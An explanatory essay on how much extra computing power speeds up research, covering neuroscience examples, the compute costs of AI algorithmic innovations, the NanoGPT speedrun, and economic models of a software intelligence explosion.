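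Computing power has replaced much of the labour in connectomics, but not all of it. Running the same tracing software on ten times as many chips would be faster but produce the same mistakes, so researchers would save more time by using the chips to train more accurate software. In the Kavli Foundation's *The Future of Computing, from Extreme to Green*, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski said in 2010 that computers had finally become fast enough for rapid progress over the next decade, a prediction that was roughly right for wiring diagrams.

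### Spike sorting

In recording, computers have taken over the similar task of sorting an electrode's mixed signals by neuron. Researchers used to do much of this by eye, using small differences in spike shape, and the results were not very reliable. In *On the Variability of Manual Spike Sorting* (Wood, Black and colleagues, 2004), people who sorted artificial recordings with known answers had average error rates of 23% for false positives and 30% for missed spikes.

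Sorting spikes by eye is now impractical. A Neuropixels probe, a needle-like device introduced in 2017, records from 384 sites 30,000 times per second, or 11.5 million measurements per second. Programs such as Kilosort use a GPU to sort a recording in roughly the time it took to make, which removes a long wait between an experiment and its result. But *SpikeInterface* (Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2020) compared six sorting programs on the same recording and found that they agreed on only a small share of the neurons. For most recordings nobody knows the true answer, so faster sorting alone can't show which program is right.

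### Do larger neural networks match the brain better?

Neuroscientists also use artificial neural networks as models of the brain. They might show the same photographs to a monkey and to an image-recognition network, then fit a formula that predicts a real neuron's response from the activity of the artificial ones. They test the formula on other photographs. *Trading places*, from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes Brain-Score, a project that ranks models by how well they do on such tests.

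If larger networks matched the brain better, buying more computing power would be a simple way to improve models of the brain. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. The ventral stream is the series of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. The study compared more than 600 networks, trained under controlled conditions with different designs, sizes and amounts of data.

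Gokce and Schrimpf found that larger networks and more training made models' choices in object-recognition tests steadily more like people's. The models' match to recordings from neurons also improved at first, especially in the later visual areas, but then levelled off with every type of network and every set of training images they tried. Some network designs and higher-quality images reduced the computing power needed to reach a given match, but the match still levelled off. The researchers conclude that enlarging current models won't produce better models of these brain areas, and that new approaches are needed.

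The experiment itself used computing power productively, because training hundreds of networks showed that a popular strategy stops working. A laboratory that could train only a few small networks would have seen the initial improvement and might have expected it to continue.

The results for language are more encouraging. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023), Antonello, Vaidya and Huth used language models to predict brain activity in three people who listened to stories in a scanner. Increasing model size 240-fold, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, improved the predictions by about 15%, or around 6% for every tenfold increase. More scanning data per person also helped. The improvement was steady over this range but required far more computing power, and in some brain regions the predictions were already close to the limit set by noise in the scans.

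Several groups now train large models directly on brain recordings. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that one of these teams plans to collect about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person. Faster chips could shorten the training, but a model that needs the full dataset can't finish training until the scanning is done.

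Better predictions might still leave researchers without an explanation, as in the dispute over Centaur in cognitive science. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* contrasts predictive models with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for a neuron's spike. With four variables, the equations predict the spike's shape and also explain it by showing that sodium flows quickly into the cell, then potassium flows out more slowly. A large network may predict the activity of many neurons without giving researchers anything as simple to reason with. More computing power could therefore bring rapid progress on Brain-Score but much less progress in understanding the brain.

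### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the idea that neuroscientists would understand the brain if they could record everything in it and had enough computing power to analyse the recordings. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that people already understand, a simulation of the MOS 6502 chip used in early Apple, Atari and Commodore machines. They had the chip's complete wiring diagram and could record all 3,510 transistors (its tiny electrical switches) at every moment while it ran one of three video games.

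"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes disabling each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three video games the chip ran, while disabling any one of a similar number had no effect. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. Those transistors performed small general operations that one game happened to need and the others did not, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that they were "Donkey Kong transistors".

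Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, although they had no direct role in controlling brightness. Averaging the activity across a region of the chip produced rhythms that resembled brain waves but didn't reveal how the chip processed information. A method that looks for patterns shared by many transistors did find signals related to the chip's clock and to reading and writing memory. None of the methods recovered the overall organisation that an engineer would describe, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers.

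More data could hardly have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had a perfect recording of the whole chip. Ten times the computing power would have let them run the same analyses faster, but their conclusions would still have been wrong. If the brain is similar in this respect, neuroscience needs better methods and theories at least as much as larger datasets. Jonas and Kording suggest trying new methods first on systems such as this chip, where researchers can check the answer.

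Jonas and Kording accept the objection that a brain is not a microprocessor. The chip uses many of the same circuits for every program, while parts of the brain specialise to some extent in tasks such as vision or movement. Damage to a brain region can therefore be more informative than the loss of a single transistor. Methods that fail on the chip might still work on the brain, but neuroscientists have few ways to check, because nobody knows the correct explanation of how the brain works.

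Another objection is that running three complicated games was a poor experiment. A researcher who could make the chip add two numbers, then two different ones, would be much more likely to find the circuit that does addition. *Trading places* describes how researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained AI models work internally, look for such circuits in artificial networks. They too can record everything, and they can rerun a network thousands of times with small changes to its inputs or parts.

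On this view, complete data are useful when researchers can also do many well-chosen experiments, and computing power lets them do those experiments quickly in any system that runs on a computer. Experiments on living brains remain slow, but an accurate simulation can help researchers choose which ones to do. Shiu and colleagues activated neurons one after another in a model of the fly brain, then tested selected ones in live flies.

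## How much computing power past AI advances needed

AI researchers rarely have to wait for a recording session or a volunteer, and their papers often state which chips they used and for how long. An analyst can therefore estimate how much computing power it took to find improvements used in well-known language models. The model size at which an improvement starts to help also matters, because researchers who can run only small tests may discard a method that would have worked well in a large model.

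### The cost of 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett took the paper that introduced it and added up the computation for every model trained in that work, including those trained only for comparison. The last column of the table converts some of these totals to time on a single H100, at a realistic 0.5 to 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour.

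| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP | H100 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | Splits text into common word fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 8–18 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Basic network design | 4 × 10^19 | 33–80 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Moves less data during the same calculation | 6.2 × 10^20 | 520–1,240 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | Balance model size against amount of text | 1.05 × 10^23 | 88,000–210,000 |
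| Multi-head latent attention, 2024 | Saves memory when the model runs | 1.56 × 10^23 | 130,000–310,000 |

Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any computation. Most of these carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors did not have to train a whole model to check that it would learn as well. But some of the nine needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory needs over many chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Nobody could have tested it properly on a single chip, however long they waited.

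Among the other 27, the computation used rose about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about twofold. Computing power per dollar rose only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. All eight innovations from 2024 used at least 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about 70 times what the Transformer used. Finding new ideas may now take more computation, or researchers may have used the chips they had. Barnett found that groups with faster hardware ran larger experiments, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

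Barnett examined whether governments could slow AI research by limiting access to computing power. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which was roughly 10^21 FLOP. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But every innovation from 2024 would have exceeded the GPT-2 limit, so the innovations within that limit are all older. If the trend toward more compute continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, or roughly one to two million H100 chip-hours.

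The count also gives every innovation equal weight and leaves out much of the computing. Papers seldom report failed attempts, and later tests of whether an idea works in large models often appear elsewhere. Companies also keep some of their best methods secret. If the Transformer's inventors had first tried 20 other designs of the same size, the total would have been 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP, still just under the GPT-2 limit. The same allowance for earlier attempts would put many of the other innovations over the limit. But the published totals can also overstate the computing a discovery required, because researchers with fewer chips might have managed with smaller experiments.

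An advance that fit under a computing limit might still have come sooner with more computing power. A group with eight H100s could repeat the Transformer experiments in 4 to 10 hours, and a group with 80 could test ten ideas that each needed that much computing in the same time, if it had ten worth testing.

### Gains that grow with the model

Compute-equivalent gain is a common measure of an improvement's value. If the old method needs 100 chip-hours to reach a certain score and the new one needs 25, the gain is 4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the gain as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method needs *C* / *f*(*C*) of compute to match what the old one achieves with *C*. A small test shows an improvement's full value if *f*(*C*) is constant, but understates its value at larger scales if *f*(*C*) rises with *C*.

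Suppose a minor adjustment has a gain of 1.4 in models of every size, while a new design has a gain that doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute per training run | H100 chip-hours | Gain from adjustment | Gain from new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1–2 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 8–20 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 80–200 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 8,000–20,000 | 1.4 | 12 |

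A laboratory that tested only at 10^18 FLOP would keep the adjustment and discard the design, which needs a third more compute than the old method at that size. If it also tested at 10^19 FLOP, it would see the design's gain double and might guess that the gain would keep growing. The extra test would use a thousandth of the compute of a test at 10^22 FLOP, but the guess could be wrong, because trends in small models don't always continue in larger ones.

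*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looked for both kinds of improvement. The researchers took a small modern Transformer, removed or replaced one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of these changes raised the compute needed less than twofold. The components' benefits also overlapped. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design, the components reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7.

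The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights. The Transformer's gain was 7.9 for an easy target and 29 for a harder one that took more compute. Extending the trend gave gains of 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels.

The other change whose benefit grew with scale was Chinchilla rebalancing, a new way to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, an estimated 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models and partly to avoidable choices, such as not counting some of the weights. A larger computing budget would have made the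 error easier to notice, but a more careful small study might also have caught it.

The remaining improvements together gave only a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying the three figures gives a total gain of about 3,400-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. On this scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, and the switch to Transformers alone accounts for 72%.

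Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result depends on extending a trend across five orders of magnitude. It also suggests that better data explains much of the measured progress. An experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports this for small models. Patel and Han paired model designs with text collections from different years and trained each pair with up to 10^19 FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, the gain was 12.0 from better text and 3.7 from better model designs. The comparison started with GPT-2, already a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch from LSTMs, which was the largest change in the other study.

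Patel and Han think many design changes helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, a benefit that small tests can't measure. They also suspect that careful text selection matters less in large models. But more chips should speed up work on text selection. A researcher can try a new filter, train a small model on the filtered text and compare scores. A training run of 10^19 FLOP takes 8 to 20 H100 chip-hours.

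### Which improvements depend on compute?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps large models a lot but helps small ones little or even harms them. They classified well-known improvements from the literature, then tested some of them in models with about 50 million and 110 million weights.

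| Change | Gain in smaller model | Gain in larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals in a stable range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode each word's position) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each word to fewer others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first three rows are supposed to be compute-independent, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The last two improved with size, as compute-dependent changes should, but still did slightly worse than the ordinary model. Multi-query attention mainly makes a finished model faster to run, a benefit that a test of training can't detect. The experiment shows that small tests can overstate or understate how much a change helps larger models, but it is weak evidence about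 which improvements are compute-dependent.

Most of the evidence for large compute-dependent gains comes from the literature. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI about the same work, Josephson (2025) suggests that compute-dependent advances may account for about 99% of the cumulative effect. If so, more computing power would let researchers find, or at least recognise, the improvements that matter most.

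Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though few training runs are at the largest scale. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be large enough to reveal a gain that depends on compute. Both positions imply that a laboratory can do useful research well below the size of its largest model, but Josephson's reply also implies that a university group with eight chips may miss a good idea that a company would notice.

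### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that made rapid progress while short of chips. US export controls limited its access to the most advanced ones. DeepSeek trained the final version of DeepSeek-V3 in 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the two models differed in many ways, so the elevenfold difference doesn't measure the effect of any one method.

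DeepSeek's example suggests that a shortage can push researchers towards more efficient methods. Its engineers used a mixture-of-experts design, saved memory with latent attention and did many calculations at lower numerical precision. But DeepSeek was not short of chips by most researchers' standards. By Barnett's figures, its experiments on latent attention used 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times as much as the Transformer paper. Its experiments on mixture-of-experts models and on predicting several words at once also used some of the largest amounts of computing power in the catalogue. The company's chief executive said that its problem was the bans on chip shipments and had never been money. Since DeepSeek made such good use of limited hardware, it might have discovered even more with ten times as much.

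### Progress in runs of a few minutes

The NanoGPT speedrun tests how far researchers can get with small experiments. Contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model (about 124 million weights) to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up (METR, 2026).

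Much of this speedup came from methods developed elsewhere. METR estimates that methods taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted methods sped it up a further 3.0 times, and inventions made for the speedrun added only another 1.6 times. Some of the imported methods had required larger experiments, so the speedrun doesn't show that a field could make all this progress with eight chips. Inventions became more common over time, making up a third of the later records but only one of the first 20.

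As the speedrun's training runs became faster, the number that eight chips could complete in a day rose from 32 to about 1,000. But METR (2026) found that the labour behind successful contributions seemed roughly stable from January 2025 onwards, at about 16 hours for each 1% improvement. This rough estimate relies on interviews with two contributors and a language model's judgement of how much work each record took. If it is about right, faster runs did not noticeably reduce the human time each improvement took, perhaps because the remaining improvements were harder to find. The history of chess programs showed a similar pattern.

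One of the latest runs costs about 66 cents at a 2024 rental price of $3.44 per H100 chip-hour. Sixteen hours of work costs about $2,400 at METR's assumed wage, which would pay for more than 3,600 runs. Training times vary by chance, so contestants need many runs to confirm a 1% gain, but skilled labour still appears to be scarcer than computing power. Ten times as many chips would probably not help them much.

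METR also gave AI agents continuous access to four machines with H100s, and experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, models from 2025, appeared to make progress, but their improvements disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real but modest improvements with the same access to chips. The computing power was useful only to agents that could choose good experiments and tell a real gain from noise.

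### Inventing a method and judging it

The speedrun's most influential invention is Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. A contestant introduced it in the third record, on a model that takes minutes to train. Developers later used it in much larger Chinese models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Someone with a few chips can therefore invent a method that is useful for training frontier models.

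Measuring how much Muon helps has taken far more work. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten rules for updating a model's weights. The fastest, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one in models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that the advantage stayed near 1.4-fold up to 1.4 billion weights if researchers adjusted the training settings correctly as the model grew, but quickly disappeared if they adjusted them incorrectly.

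Careful tuning can also make an apparent gain almost disappear. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) re-examined a variant of Muon that seemed to save a third of the compute, a 1.52-fold gain. The earlier comparison used the same settings for both versions. When Xin tuned each version separately, the gain fell to 1.03-fold, though it grew with model size. Extra computing power helps because each comparison needs many runs, and a laboratory without enough computing power for them may spend months building on an improvement that isn't real.

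Some problems appear only in very large models. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes how certain values inside models with a trillion weights can grow without limit and disrupt training. Engineers developed MuonClip, a modified version of Muon, to prevent this. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, the speedrun's founder also expects that some of its tricks won't work in larger models.

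The Transformer was easier to recognise as an advance, because its inventors saw at once that it beat the best earlier English-to-German translation system with about a 23rd of the training compute. They could not have seen how much its advantage would grow with more training compute. Barnett's low figure for the Transformer is therefore compatible with the large gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes to it, since Barnett's figure covers the compute used in the first experiments, while the gain is for models trained with thousands of times more.

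Extra computing power speeds up this process most when many ideas are waiting for a large test. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas that passed small tests, only one of which works in large models, and has enough computing power for one large test a month. It will find the good idea after five and a half months on average. With ten times the computing power, it could test all ten in the first month. But if its researchers produce only two promising ideas a month, then after the first month the extra chips will at most double the number of ideas it tests each month. The gain would be smaller if tests have to grow along with the largest AI models to remain useful, as some economic models assume.

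## Economic models and their estimates

Economists use a formula called a production function to calculate how much output a business gets from given amounts of each input. For an AI laboratory, the output is research, and the main inputs are compute and researchers' work. The formula can show how much faster research goes when only compute grows. But economists have to choose the formula's shape and the numbers in it, and they have little evidence for either.

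### The Cobb-Douglas formula

The simplest version, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas published in 1928, is:

output = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

K is research compute, L is the amount of researchers' work, and A is everything else that affects productivity. The exponent a is the compute elasticity. If a is 0.2, then 1% more compute raises output by about 0.2%. The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the output. If compute grows tenfold and L stays fixed, output grows by a factor of 10^a.

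| Compute elasticity (a) | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with 10 times the researchers | Compute needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 6.3 times | 32 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 4.0 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.67 | 4.7 times | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |

Analysts have proposed all three values. A laboratory that wants faster research should mostly hire people if 0.2 is right, and mostly buy chips if 0.67 is right.

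### Where the exponents come from

Douglas and Verstyuk got their figure of 0.2 from US national accounts. In companies that sell scientific research and development, pay makes up about 80% of value added, which is revenue minus the cost of goods and services bought from other companies. Douglas and Verstyuk treated the other 20% as the contribution of computing. The same calculation for the whole US economy gives 45% instead of 20%.

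They then compared the formula with history. Computing grew about 32-fold per decade, so the formula predicts that output should double every ten years (32^0.2 = 2), as AI papers and patents did. But this simple version leaves out growth in the number of researchers, which should have raised output further. The full formula includes that growth and still follows the long-run trends fairly well, but almost any two quantities that grow steadily for decades will appear to fit each other.

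The value of 0.2 could be too high or too low for AI research. Douglas and Verstyuk say it could be an upper bound, because other inputs, such as energy, may account for part of the 20%. But today's AI companies spend a much larger share of their money on computing than an ordinary research company does. Douglas and Verstyuk also assumed that AI research used a constant share of the country's computing, although Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

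The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of their compute, once they had adapted to having less. The estimate, which is based on guesses and some poll answers, corresponds to an exponent of 0.4. Unlike the national accounts, it covers AI researchers specifically and the compute they use for experiments. But it is still a guess about a situation that most of them have not experienced, and research may speed up less when compute is added than it slows down when compute is taken away.

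In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the exponent from AI laboratories' spending. They guessed that compute makes up between 59% and 75% of spending on compute and researchers, and used the average, 67%. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives 59%.

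### Why a spending share is not a measured effect

The values of 0.2 and 0.67 both come from how companies divide their money, not from observed increases in research speed. To see why economists accept this shortcut, suppose a laboratory spends $67 million on compute and $33 million on researchers, and this is the best possible split. The last dollar spent on compute must then produce as much research as the last dollar spent on researchers, or the managers would have moved money from one to the other. Raising compute by 1% costs $670,000 and raising researchers' work by 1% costs $330,000, so the extra compute produces about twice as much extra research. Together the two increases must raise output by 1%, so compute contributes about 0.67% and researchers 0.33%.

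The argument depends on the managers judging the value of each input correctly. If they don't, spending shares show only what a company believes each input is worth, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out. An executive who overestimates the value of compute will buy too much of it, and an analyst reading the accounts will then conclude that compute is very valuable.

Shortages cause an error in the other direction. When a laboratory can't buy as many chips as it wants at the going price, one more chip-hour is worth more to it than it costs, so the spending share understates the elasticity. Export controls put DeepSeek in this position.

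It is also unclear which spending to count as research compute, and the choice can nearly double the estimated benefit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly $4.5 billion did not go to final training runs. If all of that were research compute, its share would be 87% instead of 59%, and ten times the compute would bring 7.3 times the research instead of 3.9. Some of the money went to other things, such as artificial training data, so 87% is probably too high.

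### A faster pace or a fixed lead

Even if one of these exponents is right, the speed-up may not last. In most economic models of research, improvements become harder to find as a field advances, and a laboratory with more compute reaches the harder ones sooner.

Suppose that research effort at every laboratory triples every year, the rate that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses in its calculations. One laboratory then gets, and keeps, ten times as much compute as it would otherwise have had. Its research speeds up at first, but its pace gradually falls back towards that of the others, leaving it with a fixed lead. The lead equals the time that ordinary growth would have taken to raise research effort by as much as the extra compute did. It is about five months if the elasticity is 0.2, ten months if it is 0.4 and 17 months if it is 0.67.

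### When one input can't replace the other

In the Cobb-Douglas formula, a single researcher with enough compute could produce any amount of research, which is hard to believe. A more general formula allows compute and researchers to be worse, or better, replacements for each other:

output = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. The weight w sets how much compute matters at the start, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1 / (1 − ρ). Compute and researchers are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

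For example, let both inputs start at 1, give them equal weights and set ρ to −0.2. With ten times the compute, K^ρ falls to 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 gives 2.8 times the output. As compute grows without limit, K^ρ approaches zero and output approaches 0.5^−5, or 32 times its starting level, which the laboratory cannot exceed without adding researchers.

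| ρ | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 10 times the compute | With 100 times | With unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 times | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 times | 7.7 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |

For a tenfold increase in compute, the choice of ρ makes fairly little difference over most of this range. The weight on compute matters more. With ρ at −0.2, raising that weight from one-half to two-thirds increases the gain from 2.8 times to 4.1 times. ρ becomes crucial only when one input grows enormously while the other stays fixed.

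The formula also shows why we might not learn how much gaining compute helps from Greenblatt's question about losing it. With equal weights and ρ at −0.2, cutting a researcher's compute to a tenth makes them 3.6 times slower, but increasing it tenfold makes them only 2.8 times faster.

### The software intelligence explosion

Most of these estimates come from a debate about what would happen if the number of researchers increased hugely while compute stayed fixed. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress would accelerate through better software alone. Each improvement would let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner.

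When compute and researchers have equal weights, the ceilings in the table also apply to unlimited researchers with fixed compute. At ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited number of perfect AI researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most 32. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, the limit falls to 7.6.

Whether the loop would accelerate depends on a number called the returns to research effort, or r. If doubling all the research done so far makes the software twice as efficient, r is 1. Progress speeds up with each round of improvement if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress.

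Those estimates assume that automated researchers don't need more compute for experiments. If they do, and the Cobb-Douglas formula is right, the relevant figure is r × (1 − a), because only the researchers' part of the input grows. The more extra compute speeds up research, the less AI researchers can achieve without it. Ho and Whitfill's exponent of 0.67 reduces their own estimates to between 0.4 and 0.63, so progress would slow down. With Douglas and Verstyuk's exponent of 0.2, the range would be 0.96 to 1.5, and an explosion would look likely.

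Greenblatt's figures put r × (1 − a) very close to the threshold. If software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, compute fourfold and researchers' effective work 1.6-fold, and the exponent a is 0.4, the value is about 0.9. If efficiency grows fourfold instead, it is 0.99. Greenblatt later thought that better algorithms might raise the output of AI workers by much more than they reduce the compute needed for training, which could roughly double the value.

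Other recent calculations leave the matter open too:

- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found a software intelligence explosion in 49% of simulations. The model requires AI systems both to take over more research tasks and to do them with less compute, and each has to improve fast enough. It counts only the inference compute that runs automated researchers and leaves out experiments, so including them would probably lower the 49%.
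- *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on a general index of AI capability made research at least 15% more productive. A rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, though it has been increasing.
- Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%.

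Automation also changes how extra compute affects research. In the formulas above, chips only run experiments and people do all the thinking. If AI systems can do everything a researcher does, a laboratory with ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments and automated researchers. Research output then also grows tenfold, unless the researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for results. An exponent estimated from years when people did all the research could therefore be much too low for the near future.

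### Davidson's case against the ceilings

Economists' estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. A well-known estimate for US manufacturing corresponds to −0.4, which would limit the speed-up to about sixfold. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such figures are weak evidence about AI research.

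The data behind these estimates usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the amount of labour per machine, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, and economists chose it largely because it is mathematically convenient.

Factories in these studies also hired more workers of the same kind, while AI researchers could become smarter and faster, not just more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one, and the median answer was six times.

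Another argument is that businesses reorganise. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce may not have enough machines for everyone, but over several years it can find ways of working that need fewer machines. Long-run estimates of ρ are therefore closer to zero. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. The argument should also apply to extra compute. A laboratory that receives ten times the chips may waste many of them at first, then learn to use them for automated searches it would not have considered before.

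Davidson also argues that the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips is fixed, because better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. A sceptic could answer that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models, which also grow. Davidson replies that over the decade to 2025, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

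This reply is weaker if much of the measured progress came from models getting larger. Epoch AI points out that earlier analyses of an intelligence explosion made one look too unlikely by underestimating the rate of software progress, but also ignored innovations that help large models more than small ones. If a few such innovations account for most of the gain, measured progress could have stayed fast even while researchers ran fewer large experiments and found fewer new ideas.

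Davidson's most direct objection is that a ceiling below ten times is implausible, because unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of a laboratory's software more efficient. Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. But this argument relies on judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could just as well accept the low ceiling.

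On this view, compute would barely slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop the later ones. Different values of ρ within Davidson's range give different results even before progress nears the ceiling. With equal weights, a thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress 32-fold if ρ is 0, but only about tenfold if ρ is −0.2. In 2025 Davidson put the chance of a very large explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, defining "very large" as software alone achieving as much in less than a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

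### Data from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from AI company data. They collected 27 firm-years (one company in one year each) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee.

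In the simpler of two models, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. At that elasticity, ten times the compute would produce 4.6 times the research under the CES formula with equal weights, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

Their other model counts experiments instead of raw compute. It divides research compute by the compute used for the company's training runs, on the assumption that a useful test must be a reasonable fraction of the size of the largest models. For example, a company whose research compute is ten times that of its main training run has enough for 1,000 tests at 1% of the run's size. If research compute and the training run both grow tenfold, it still has enough for only 1,000, so the added research compute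 would bring no gain from this source, whatever the elasticity of substitution.

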